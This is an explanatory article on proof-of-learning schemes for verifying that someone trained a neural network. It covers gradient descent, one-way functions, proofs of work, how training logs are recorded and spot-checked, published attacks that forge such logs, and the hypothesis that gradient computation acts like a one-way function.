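# Proof-of-learning and the hypothesis that gradient computation works like a one-way function

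## Gradient descent, one-way functions and proofs of work

Proof-of-learning schemes let whoever trained a machine-learning model show that they did the computation. The trainer logs the training run, and someone else recomputes parts of it to check that the results match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for disputes over who owns a model and for training jobs that the model's owner has distributed across outside computers that may return wrong results.

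They argued that proof-of-learning is secure because reversing gradient descent, the training procedure, takes at least as much work as running it, so someone who holds only the finished model cannot easily work backwards to a convincing log. In 2022, members of the group proposed a related hypothesis, that gradient calculations on data play a role similar to that of one-way functions in cryptography. The comparison links machine learning to one-way functions and proofs of work, both of which have more exact meanings than their names suggest.

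### Gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through layers of multiplication and addition that use these weights. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs, usually starting from random ones.

Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a single number that measures the gap between the model's outputs and the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. No formula gives the best weights for a deep network, so trainers lower the loss in small steps. They use the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Moving each weight in the direction opposite to its entry's sign lowers the loss, provided the moves are small enough.

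Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every move would be slow. Trainers instead draw a batch, a small random set of training examples, and use the gradient on that. One such update is a gradient step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η · ∇L_t(W_(t−1))

W_(t−1) and W_t are all the weights before and after step t. L_t is the average loss on that step's batch, ∇L_t is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move.

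A model with one weight w might predict y as w·x, with squared error as its loss and a single training example, x = 2 and y = 6. At w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2·(w·x − y)·x = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step moves w from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large model updates billions of weights at once in the same way.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch has 500 steps, and 200 epochs make 100,000 steps. The steps have to run in order because each starts from the weights produced by the previous one. The starting weights, the make-up of the batches and small differences between chips introduce randomness, so two runs on the same data take different paths.

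Each step consists of a forward pass, which runs the batch through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because each layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its own weights and one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer. A whole step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. For a plain network with N weights, that is roughly 6N arithmetic operations per example, or 6 trillion per step for a billion weights and a batch of a thousand. The backward pass is an ordinary part of training and does not run training in reverse.

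### One-way functions

Informally, a function is one-way if anyone can compute it and nobody can undo it. Cryptographers make this exact. A function f from strings of bits to strings of bits is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- Some algorithm computes f(x) in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of x.
- Take any randomised algorithm A that runs in time polynomial in n, choose an n-bit string x uniformly at random, and give A the value f(x). The probability that A returns some x′ with f(x′) = f(x) is negligible in n.

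A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², and so on), as 2^(−n) does. A constant probability of 1/1000 is not negligible, so f is not one-way if an algorithm can invert it with that probability. A does not have to recover the original x, because any input that gives the same output counts.

Because x is chosen at random, this is a claim about average-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs. An algorithm could still solve such a problem on all but one input in a million, and a cipher built on it would then protect almost nobody. A one-way function must be hard to invert on nearly every randomly chosen input.

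Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Anyone can check a proposed x′ by computing f(x′), so if P equalled NP, finding x′ would be easy too, and no function could be one-way. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect to see a proof. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ.

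Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) presents five possible worlds, originally proposed by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo. In one, P and NP differ, but hard cases are so rare that random cases are easy. In another, random cases are hard, but nobody can generate a hard case together with its solution, and there are still no one-way functions.

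In practice cryptographers use functions that have withstood years of attack. The most familiar are hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, likens the result to a digital fingerprint that changes completely when the tiniest detail of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 256 bits. An attacker might want any of three things from a hash function h:

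| Target | What the attacker has | What the attacker looks for | Tries, for an ideal n-bit hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-image | An output y | Any x with h(x) = y | About 2^n |
| Second pre-image | An input x | A different x′ with h(x′) = h(x) | About 2^n |
| Collision | Only h itself | Any two different inputs with the same output | About 2^(n/2) |

Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so security depends on nobody being able to find one. Finding a collision takes less computation than finding a pre-image because the attacker can use any pair of inputs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs tried. Resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to another. For example, a one-way function altered to ignore the last bit of its input is as hard to invert as before, but anyone can make a collision by flipping that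 bit.

Such trust can turn out to be misplaced. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, which include a signature scheme built only on hash functions. A week earlier, Cook (2026) had argued in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that hash functions such as SHA-256 have little mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, and that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten them.

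### Proofs of work

A proof of work is evidence that one party, the prover, performed a stated amount of computation. Another party, the verifier, can check this evidence with little computation.

Proof of work began as a way to deter junk mail. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a mail program discard any message whose sender had not computed a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the destination. The function should be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing it a thousand times should take about a thousand times as much work as computing it once. In the paper's example, computing the function takes ten seconds and checking the result takes a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a bulk mailer could send only 8,640 messages per machine per day.

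Dwork and Naor's simplest candidate was extracting square roots modulo a large prime. The recipient can check a root with one multiplication, but finding it by known methods takes at least about as many multiplications as the prime has binary digits, around a thousand for the size they suggested. Because the sender hashes the message first and does the computation only on the hash, a sender who found a second pre-image (another message with the same hash) could cheat by reusing the earlier result. Dwork and Naor give the example of a department store that has done the computation for one sale announcement and then looks for an ending to the next one that produces the same hash.

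Jakobsson and Juels (1999), in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, gave the proof of work its name and a general definition. In a proof of work, a prover shows a verifier that she performed a certain amount of computation within a certain interval of time. The interval matters because a spammer under Dwork and Naor's scheme could spend months stockpiling answers before sending anything. A proof of work is "(w, p)-hard" if a prover who performs at most w steps in the interval convinces the verifier with probability at most p, ignoring a vanishingly small term. Its "advantage" is the ratio of the prover's work to the verifier's.

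In their example, the verifier picks a random string x, computes y = h(x) with a one-way function h, and sends the prover y and all but the last k bits of x. The prover then has to find a pre-image of y, which takes at most 2^k tries. Revealing most of x makes an otherwise infeasible inversion feasible, and the verifier controls how much work it takes by choosing k.

One-wayness alone does not guarantee that solving the puzzle takes that much work. A function could copy the last twenty bits of its input into its output and still be one-way, as long as the rest of the input stayed hard to recover, but a twenty-bit puzzle made from it would take no work to solve. Jakobsson and Juels therefore base their hardness claim on the random oracle model, an idealisation in which h returns an independent random output for every new input.

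Hashcash removed the need for a challenge from the verifier. Back first proposed the system in 1997, without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work, and describes it in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). The sender looks for a string that includes the recipient's address and whose hash begins with a set number of zero bits. Anyone can check the result, and nobody has a secret shortcut for finding it, whereas Dwork and Naor had provided a shortcut for trusted authorities. The recipient keeps a list of used strings so that no sender can use one twice. Back concedes that a determined attacker could still prepare strings for a year and release them all on one day.

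Suppose a hash must start with twenty zero bits, the default in the Hashcash tool according to Ubuntu's manual. The sender appends a counter to the address and date and hashes the result. If the first twenty bits are not all zero, the sender raises the counter by one and tries again. Each bit of a good hash is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so a try succeeds with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, and the average search takes about a million tries. About 37% of searches need more than 1,048,576 tries, and about 1% need more than 4.8 million. The recipient computes one hash and counts the zeros, so the advantage, in Jakobsson and Juels's terms, is about a million. Each further zero bit doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's.

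Bitcoin made such puzzles the basis of a currency. In the design Nakamoto described in *Bitcoin* (2008), participants gather transactions into a block, add the hash of the previous block, and vary a number in the block until its hash begins with enough zeros. Altering an old transaction changes its block's hash and breaks the link to the next block, so a forger has to redo the work for that block and every later one.

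### Moderate cost and infeasibility

A machine that computes a trillion hashes a second solves the twenty-bit puzzle in about a microsecond. It would need more than 10^57 years to find a pre-image of a given 256-bit output by trial and error. Both tasks consist of searching for an input with a suitable hash, but the search in a proof of work must take a predictable amount of computation, while a function is one-way only if the search is infeasible.

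Neither property implies the other. Dwork and Naor based a pricing function on squaring modulo a prime, which is not one-way because square roots modulo a prime can be computed in polynomial time. They also thought the broken hash function Snefru might still be usable for pricing mail. An attack could find a second message with the same Snefru hash in about 2^24 (17 million) operations, which ruled it out for protecting secrets.

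The two also respond differently to progress. If someone finds an inversion method a thousand times faster than the old one, a search that took 2^256 tries takes the equivalent of about 2^246, which is still infeasible. The same improvement cuts the twenty-bit puzzle from a million tries to a thousand. Constant factors like this don't affect whether a function meets the formal definition of one-way, but they determine how much work a proof of work requires. Dwork and Naor remarked that there was a theory of one-way functions but virtually none of moderately hard ones. That gap was tolerable for their purpose, because a spammer who found a shortcut would do limited damage before the authority changed the function. A shortcut is harder to tolerate in a dispute over who owns a model, because the outcome may depend on a single log.

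Proof-of-learning draws on both one-way functions and proofs of work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, compare the intermediate weights of a training run to the secret behind a proof of work, the inverse of a one-way function. Their scheme, though, requires that faking a training log take at least as much work as honest training. One advantage over hash puzzles is that this work produces a model somebody wants, whereas Dwork and Naor regretted that their computations served no purpose except deterrence. The drawback is that training is harder to check. A verifier can confirm the result of a million hash attempts with a single hash, but the obvious way to check a gradient step is to compute it again in full.

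## How proof-of-learning records and checks a training run

In the scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the prover saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k gradient steps. The verifier can start from any checkpoint, redo the next k steps and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. Redoing every step would take as much computation as training the model again, so the verifier redoes only the stretches where the weights moved furthest.

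### Provers, verifiers and adversaries

In an ownership dispute, the prover is a party who claims to have trained the model, and the verifier is a court or other legal body. In outsourced training, each hired worker is a prover and the model's owner is the verifier. The owner sends the workers batches of data, and they return updated weights and their logs. In both cases, Jia and colleagues assume the verifier is honest.

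The adversary wants to produce a log that passes verification without doing the training. Jia and colleagues assume that the adversary has the final weights W_T, for example by stealing them, and knows the architecture, loss function and training settings. They also assume that the adversary has the full training dataset and can alter it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, later called this last ability essential to their attacks on the scheme.

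The adversary lacks the randomness of the original run: the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the small numerical variations of the hardware. Every intermediate checkpoint depends on these, so the adversary knows the final weights but does not know the checkpoints that led to them.

A log is valid if the verifier could reconstruct all of it. Because the verifier checks only part of a log, an invalid one may also pass. Jia and colleagues distinguish four kinds of spoof:

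| Spoof | Model at the end of the log | The log itself |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | The prover's | The same as the prover's |
| Stochastic | The prover's | Valid, but different from the prover's |
| Structurally correct | The prover's | Invalid, but passes verification |
| Distillation-based | An altered copy that performs about as well | Valid |

Nothing stops an adversary from doing the training in full, and Jia and colleagues do not count that as a failure. They call a spoof dishonest only if it costs less than honest training. Their two cost requirements are:

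E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T]

E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

C_T is the computation and storage needed to train the model, C_V the amount needed to verify the log, and C_A the amount needed for any spoofing strategy. E[ ] is the expected value, used because all three vary from run to run.

The first inequality makes verification worthwhile, and the second is the security requirement. This requirement is modest by cryptographic standards, since an adversary with the same resources as the owner may succeed. It is also hard to establish, because it covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet. Jia and colleagues supported it with arguments and with experiments on particular spoofs. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares many authors with the original paper, acknowledges that the original work had no formal security analysis.

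### The log

The log has four parts, each indexed by training step:

- the weights, saved at every k-th step;
- the indices of the training examples in each batch;
- hashes of those examples, which Jia and colleagues call signatures;
- auxiliary information, such as the learning rate, the architecture, the loss function and the optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights).

The prover can leave the training procedure unchanged and just save these things along the way. In Jia and colleagues' published code, each checkpoint also includes the optimiser's internal state. Many optimisers use momentum, so each update includes a fading average of earlier gradients, and the weights alone are not enough to recompute the next step.

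Checkpoints take up most of the storage. One of the models in the experiments was ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, trained on the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. With batches of 128, an epoch had 390 steps, and 200 epochs took 78,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes about 1.1 megabytes. Saving one every ten steps gives 7,800 checkpoints, or about 8.4 gigabytes, and saving momentum as well would double that.

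Saving once per epoch would take only about 0.2 gigabytes. Many trainers do this anyway, so that they can resume after a crash or go back to the best version of the model. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size, and Jia and colleagues found that it adds little error. For a given k, the log grows in proportion to the number of training steps, though they had hoped for a proof whose size would ideally stay constant.

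In the 2021 protocol, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it and a thief can't copy its contents. The prover then signs the encrypted log with their own private key and publishes it, or just the signature, with a timestamp or on a public ledger. The date lets the owner show that the log is older than the theft, since anyone who copies it later will have a later date. Somebody therefore has to appoint the verifier, or at least issue the verifier's key, before there is a dispute.

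### Checking the starting weights

Suppose a thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps and logs them honestly. Every step in the log is valid, so the thief can pass off the owner's final weights as a lucky random initialization. To prevent this, the verifier checks the run's starting weights before checking any steps.

Many honest runs start from trained weights, because adapting an existing model usually takes less compute than training a new one. For these runs, Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust, in which the prover must supply an earlier published proof for the starting weights. That proof may rest on a still earlier one, and so on back to a random start. A verifier who keeps a record of proofs that have already passed can look up the earlier proof instead of checking it again.

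The probability that an honest chain passes is the product of the probabilities that each of its logs passes. If each honest log passes with probability 95%, a chain of five passes with probability 77%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the use of very long chains.

A prover with no earlier proof must have started from random weights and must name the distribution they came from. The prover has to choose from a public list of well-known methods, so an adversary can't invent a distribution to fit the weights it already has. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. For every value v, the test compares the share of the layer's weights at or below v with the share that the named distribution predicts. The largest gap between the two gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the weights came from the distribution.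 If any layer's p-value is below a chosen level, 0.01 in the experiments, the verifier rejects the log.

The test detects even a little training. For ResNet-20, the lowest p-value of any layer fell below 0.01 after seven steps on average. For ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell below that level after one step. At that point, the two models classified 10.5% and 1.1% of validation images correctly, barely better than guessing. A thief therefore can't pass off fully trained weights as a random start.

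The test can also reject honest provers. ResNet-20 has twenty layers of weights, and if the verifier tests each at the 0.01 level, a random start fails on at least one layer about 18% of the time. A stricter level for each layer solves this. Jia and colleagues mention one such adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, but they call for it only when the layers are not initialised independently, even though the 18% figure assumes independence. The test also ignores which weight has which value, and Zhang and colleagues used this to choose starting weights that pass the test and lie close to the final ones.

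### Recomputing part of the run

Once the starting weights have passed, the verifier works through the log one epoch at a time:

1. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
2. Pick the Q pairs that are furthest apart.
3. For each of these pairs, confirm that the training examples match the hashes in the log.
4. Load the earlier checkpoint, W_t, and run the k logged steps from it. Call the result W′_(t+k).
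5. Compare W′_(t+k) with the logged checkpoint W_(t+k). If the distance between them, the reproduction error, is greater than a threshold δ, reject the whole log.

The first two operations take little compute because they need only subtraction and sorting. Nearly all the compute goes to the fourth, which repeats Q·k gradient steps per epoch. If an epoch has S steps, the verifier repeats a fraction Q·k/S of the training.

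With 390 steps per epoch and k = 10, each epoch has 39 stretches between checkpoints. A verifier with Q = 5 recomputes five of them, or 50 of the 390 steps (about 13%). Over 200 epochs, that is 10,000 of 78,000 steps. Q cannot be more than 39, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and at 39 the verifier repeats the whole run. The first requirement on computation therefore holds for every choice of Q, ignoring the small amount of computation needed for the comparisons.

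In this example, the prover does about 8 times as much work as the verifier, compared with about a million times as much for the twenty-bit hash puzzle. Checking a single one-step stretch per epoch would raise the ratio to 390, but only if the prover saved a checkpoint at every step. The default settings in Jia and colleagues' code, k = 100 and Q = 2, lower the ratio because the verifier repeats 200 of every 390 steps, or about half the training.

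The verifier also needs the data. If the dataset is private, the prover can publish only hashes of the examples at first and hand over the examples when the verifier asks for them, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The prover can't invent data later to make invalid steps look right, because it wouldn't match the hashes.

Lazy verification delays disclosure but does little to limit it. Each epoch shuffles the examples into new batches, so the verifier checks different ones each time. In the example with 50 steps out of 390, any given training picture has an 87% chance of going unchecked in one epoch. By Jia and colleagues' formula, its chance of going unchecked in all 200 epochs is about one in a trillion, so the verifier ends up seeing the entire dataset. Checking even one step per epoch would expose about 40% of it over the 200 epochs. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two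 parties could use multi-party computation, computing on the data jointly without revealing it, though this adds overhead.

### The need for a tolerance

An exact match between W′_(t+k) and W_(t+k) would be the simplest test, but honest provers would fail it. A graphics processor adds up many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Since the processor rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Jia and colleagues represent this with a noise term z_t in the gradient step:

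W_t = W_(t−1) − η · ∇L_t(W_(t−1)) + z_t

Each step adds a tiny amount of noise, so the next step starts from slightly different weights. Over thousands of steps, two runs drift apart. This fits a theorem in the same paper that the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of training grows linearly with the number of steps.

Jia and colleagues judge whether a distance is large by comparing it with a reference distance, d_ref. This is the average distance between the final weights of two models that they trained independently with the same architecture and dataset, but with different starting weights and batch orders. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, d_ref was about 71 in straight-line distance. The normalised reproduction error is the largest reproduction error in a run divided by d_ref. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and a value near 1 means the recomputed weights are about as far from the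 logged ones as those of an unrelated model.

They measured it in four ways. The l1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all the weights, l2 is the straight-line distance, and l∞ is the largest difference in any single weight. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues report these averages:

| Distance | ResNet-20, one step | ResNet-20, whole run | ResNet-50, one step | ResNet-50, whole run |
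|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.002 | 0.903 |
| l2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.002 | 0.815 |
| l∞ | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.532 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.0 | 0.383 |

The whole-run figures come from repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order and the same settings. For ResNet-20, the l2 distance between the new and original final weights was still more than 95% of the distance between unrelated models. A verifier who retrained the model and compared only the end points would therefore learn very little. Restricting the software to deterministic operations cut the ResNet-20 figure to 56.9% but did not help with ResNet-50. Restarting from each logged checkpoint keeps the errors from building up. Even with k at about one epoch, the normalised error stayed well below 1.

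The threshold δ has to be larger than any honest reproduction error and smaller than the reference distance, d_ref. For one-step checks on ResNet-20, the upper limit is about a thousand times the lower one. In their blog post, Jia and colleagues put δ at about a hundredth of d_ref. The paper also suggests setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates, and adds that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges. The default l2 threshold in the code is 10, or about 14% of d_ref for ResNet-20, although that applies to stretches of 100 steps.

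An honest log has to pass every comparison, which favors a generous threshold δ. With Q = 5 and 200 epochs, there are 1,000 comparisons. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, the whole log would pass only 37% of the time. But a larger threshold also tolerates larger errors in a forged log, and later attacks exploited this. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can yet choose the best δ, because there is no precise model of how the noise affects training. They also insist that the verifier should set the checkpoint interval k, since a prover who can leave long gaps between checkpoints also gets a larger tolerance. In an ownership dispute, the log is older than the case, so in practice provers would need to know the rule for k before they start training.

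A threshold tied to d_ref also takes no account of how far the weights moved in the stretch under test. Late in training, when updates are often small, the tolerance may be larger than the whole movement. Later schemes measure the error relative to movement. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) divides it by the distance between the two checkpoints. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide it by the distance the weights move when the verifier reruns the stretch. If a prover logs the same weights twice and claims to have trained in between, the error under *SciCheck* is 1, however short the stretch.

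That still leaves the problem of choosing a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier finds when it reruns parts of its own training. For a small image classifier, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the movement, depending on the verifier's run. At 0.84, a forged stretch could miss its logged end point by most of the distance it was supposed to cover and still pass.

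### Checking the largest updates first

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small. Trainers keep the learning rate low enough to avoid overshooting, whereas an adversary who wants to save work has to reach W_T either in a few very large steps or with a jump that didn't come from training.

One test of the rule used a log made by joining two genuine ones. The adversary has stolen W_T and first trains it for one more epoch, which produces a slightly different model that works about as well and a valid log of that epoch. This log fails on its own because W_T is not a random start and the adversary has no earlier proof for it. The adversary therefore trains a second model from random weights for a small number of steps, s, and puts that log in front of the first one.

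The combined log starts from properly random weights and ends at a good model. Every step is genuine except one, where the weights jump from the second model's last checkpoint, W′_s, to the stolen W_T. If s is also one epoch, the adversary has computed 780 steps to claim a model that took 78,000.

A verifier who picked steps at random would probably miss the jump. With checkpoints at every step and one random check per epoch, the chance of finding it is 1 in 390. Under the largest-update rule, one check per epoch (Q = 1) is enough. Jia and colleagues found that the jump was about as large as the reference distance, as expected for two unrelated models, and much larger than any genuine update in the log, so the verifier would pick it first. One gradient step from W′_s leads to weights close to W′_s and far from W_T, so the log fails. For a log of 200 epochs, this check would take 200 gradient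 steps, or about 0.3% of the training.

The result depends on the jump being among the Q largest updates in its epoch. Jia and colleagues noted that an adversary who knows Q could use an enormous learning rate to make Q genuine updates that are even larger than the jump. They suggested using a larger Q, checking some extra updates at random, or regularly testing the model's performance, which such large updates would probably damage. Later attacks also targeted the rule of checking the Q largest updates.

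Random checks are better suited to forgeries that are spread through the log. Nguyen and colleagues check ten random stretches, drawn using randomness that becomes available only after the prover commits to the checkpoints. If the prover never computed half of the run, the chance that all ten draws miss that half is about 0.1%, and none of the half-fabricated runs in their tests passed. When a tenth of the run was missing, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of model. They estimate a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching a single altered stretch. Their models had at most about 500,000 weights. But Liu and Sharma (2026) also rely on replaying randomly chosen steps in *Training Witnesses*, and they have tested their system on language models with up to two billion weights.

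## What the one-way-function hypothesis says

The hypothesis comes from one sentence in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), according to which the inventors of proof-of-learning hypothesized that "gradient calculations on data play a role similar to one-way functions". All seven inventors are among the paper's eight authors, so they are describing their own earlier thinking. They cite Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, which introduced public-key cryptography, and promise to revisit the hypothesis. In 2023 they revised the paper, retitled it *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, and kept the sentence.

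### From a claim about cost to a hypothesis

In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues mention one-way functions only when they review proof of work, which they say relies largely on such functions to make a computation harder to do than to check. They distinguish proof-of-learning from earlier proofs of work, which deterred abuse by requiring heavy computation. They still expect proof-of-learning to help against hired workers who sabotage a training job with corrupted updates, because the work is checked.

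Jia and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim that gradient descent is hard to invert. In the introduction to their 2021 paper, they say that inverting it takes at least as much work as training. On a conference poster, they call inversion "more expensive than training". In the paper's security analysis, they know of no way to prove the claim, so they conjecture that inverting a training run with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much work as training the same model. Root-finding methods start from a guess and improve it until an equation holds. The conjecture doesn't cover other ways of inverting a run, or forgeries that don't involve inversion.

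Fang and colleagues use "thus" to infer the hypothesis from this claim, but it does not follow. Subtracting one from a number takes as much computation as adding one, so adding one is at least as hard to invert as to compute, yet it is not a one-way function. The definition of a one-way function also requires an input length that can grow, a random distribution of inputs and a class of adversaries. The hypothesis specifies none of these, and the choices are not obvious. For example, the input length might be the number of weights, the number of steps or the size of the dataset. An adversary in proof-of-learning also faces one particular trained model, not the output of a randomly chosen input.

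The hypothesis is therefore an analogy. Its meaning depends on which computation is treated as the function and which of its inputs must be hard to find.

### Three things that could be hard to recover

A gradient step takes weights and a batch of data and returns new weights. Jia and colleagues were thinking of the weights. Given W_t, the adversary looks for earlier weights W_(t−1) that satisfy

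W_(t−1) − W_t − η · ∇L_t(W_(t−1)) = 0

The adversary can't recover the previous weights by adding the last update back on, because computing that update requires those same weights. Finding them is called step inversion. Any batch that makes the equation hold gives a valid step, even if the owner didn't use it. To produce a whole log, the adversary has to keep inverting steps until it reaches weights that could pass for a random initialization.

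The words "gradient calculations on data" better describe data inversion, where the attacker knows the weights and the gradient and wants the training examples. The difficulty of data inversion matters for privacy but does little to protect a log, because the 2021 threat model already gives the adversary the full dataset. Inventing data is more of a threat, because an adversary who could write down any two checkpoints and use little compute to find a batch leading from one to the other could make up the whole path and fill in the data afterwards. That may be harder than data inversion, since there may be no batch that connects two made-up checkpoints, whereas in data inversion some real batch produced the gradient.

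An ownership dispute turns on the run as a whole. The adversary knows the final weights W_T and the dataset D, and needs a starting point and a sequence of batches that lead to W_T by valid steps. Any such path will do. Fang and colleagues call the assumption that nobody can find one cheaply "cheapness". For every algorithm F that takes D and W_T and returns a valid log ending in W_T, they require

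E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

C is the resources needed to produce a log, and P is a log from honest training that ends in the same weights. This covers fewer logs than the security requirement in the 2021 paper, which also applies to invalid logs that pass verification.

A model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w·x, shows how the three problems differ. With x = 2, y = 6 and a learning rate of 0.05, a gradient step changes w to 0.6w + 1.2, so a weight of 1 becomes 1.8.

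- For step inversion, the adversary starts from 1.8, subtracts 1.2 and divides by 0.6, which gives back 1.
- For data inversion, the attacker knows that the gradient at w = 1 was −16. The example x = 2, y = 6 gives that gradient, but so do x = 1, y = 9 and x = 4, y = 6. The attacker can't tell which was used, and a forger could substitute one for another.
- To find a path, someone who knows only the final weight, 1.8, can claim to have started at 0 and taken one step on the example x = 3, y = 6. That step leads exactly to 1.8.

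Inversion is easy in all three senses here, except that the attacker can't identify the original example. So gradient descent is not in general hard to invert, and any difficulty must come from the model. Fang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the complexity and non-linearity of training deep networks.

If an adversary could invert training steps with little computation and get back to a suitable start, they would also have a path that takes little computation to produce. But such a path might exist even if steps were impossible to invert, because the adversary could look for one by training forwards.

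### Hash puzzles and training logs compared

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines proof of work and proof-of-learning as two cases of a general "proof-of-anything", which must meet two conditions. Checking a proof must take negligible resources compared with producing it, and the core function must be irreversible, meaning that nobody can reproduce its output without knowing the whole input or forge the same proof from a different input. A hash puzzle fits this well. For proof-of-learning, the core function is the training step, and the paper gives no argument that it is irreversible. *PoLO* also reports that others have forged proof-of-learning logs, and that checking takes nearly as many resources as training. By the paper's own account, then, proof-of-learning in its 2021 form does not meet the general definition.

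| | Hash puzzle | Proof-of-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward function | Hashing a string | Taking a gradient step |
| What is secret | The solution, until somebody finds it | The starting weights, batch order and checkpoints of the original run |
| Cost of cheating relative to honest work | The same for an ideal hash, since everyone has to search | At least the same, by assumption |
| Source of cheap checking | One hash confirms the result of a long search | The verifier repeats only some of the steps |
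| Matching | Exact | Approximate, within the threshold δ |
| Fresh challenge | Usually: a random string from the verifier, an address and date, or the hash of the previous block | No: the prover chooses the starting weights and the batches |

In a hash puzzle, the honest prover inverts the function by searching for an input with a suitable hash, and the verifier runs the function forwards once. In proof-of-learning, the honest prover and the verifier both run the function forwards, and only a forger might want to invert it. So "a role similar to one-way functions" can't mean the role they have in proof of work, where honest work takes a lot of computation because the function is hard to invert.

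Password storage is a closer comparison. A computer can store the output of a one-way function applied to each password, and a user logs in by supplying the password itself. In proof-of-learning, the final weights correspond to the stored output and the log to the password. The comparison fits Jia and colleagues' description of the intermediate weights as a secret.

A password thief has to find an input that gives one exact output, which a good one-way function makes infeasible. A forger of training logs, however, can use any valid path to the same weights, or an invalid one that passes verification, without guessing the owner's checkpoints. Deng and colleagues make the related point that two honest runs may diverge because of hardware noise and random batches, but this divergence does not make a log hard to forge.

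The lack of a fresh challenge also helps a thief forge a proof. A spammer must solve a new puzzle for each address and date, whereas the thief's target stays the same from the day the model leaks, so the thief can spend months on it.

### How little the scheme asks of inversion

Proof-of-learning requires far less than one-wayness. If a model took $1 million of computing to train, the scheme would meet its security requirement as long as forging the log also cost $1 million. A thief would then have no financial reason to forge a log, since they could train a model for the same money.

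The requirement has to be about how much computation forgery takes, because forgery is always possible in principle. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, observe that an attacker with unlimited resources could search through all possible training records until one ended in the target model. Exhaustive search can also invert one-way functions, but they have a wide safety margin. Proof-of-learning has no such margin, because a forger who finds a way to produce a valid record with half the computation of training has broken it.

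Jia and colleagues' main argument for their claim about how much computation inversion takes supports only this weak requirement. Any numerical method for inverting a training step has to evaluate the inversion equation at least once, if only to check its answer. That evaluation requires computing a gradient, which accounts for nearly all the computation in a training step, so inverting a step takes at least about as much computation as performing one.

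This would be true of almost any function that people invert by guessing and checking, including easy ones, but it fails where a formula gives the answer directly. In the one-weight model, for example, a subtraction and a division undo the step without computing a gradient. Jia and colleagues point out that nobody knows such a formula for deep networks, so the bound depends on the lack of a shortcut.

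### Where the cheap checking comes from

Checking a single hash in a hash puzzle gives evidence that the entire search was done, but recomputing a gradient step shows only that this step was valid. A proof-of-learning verifier saves work by leaving most steps unchecked.

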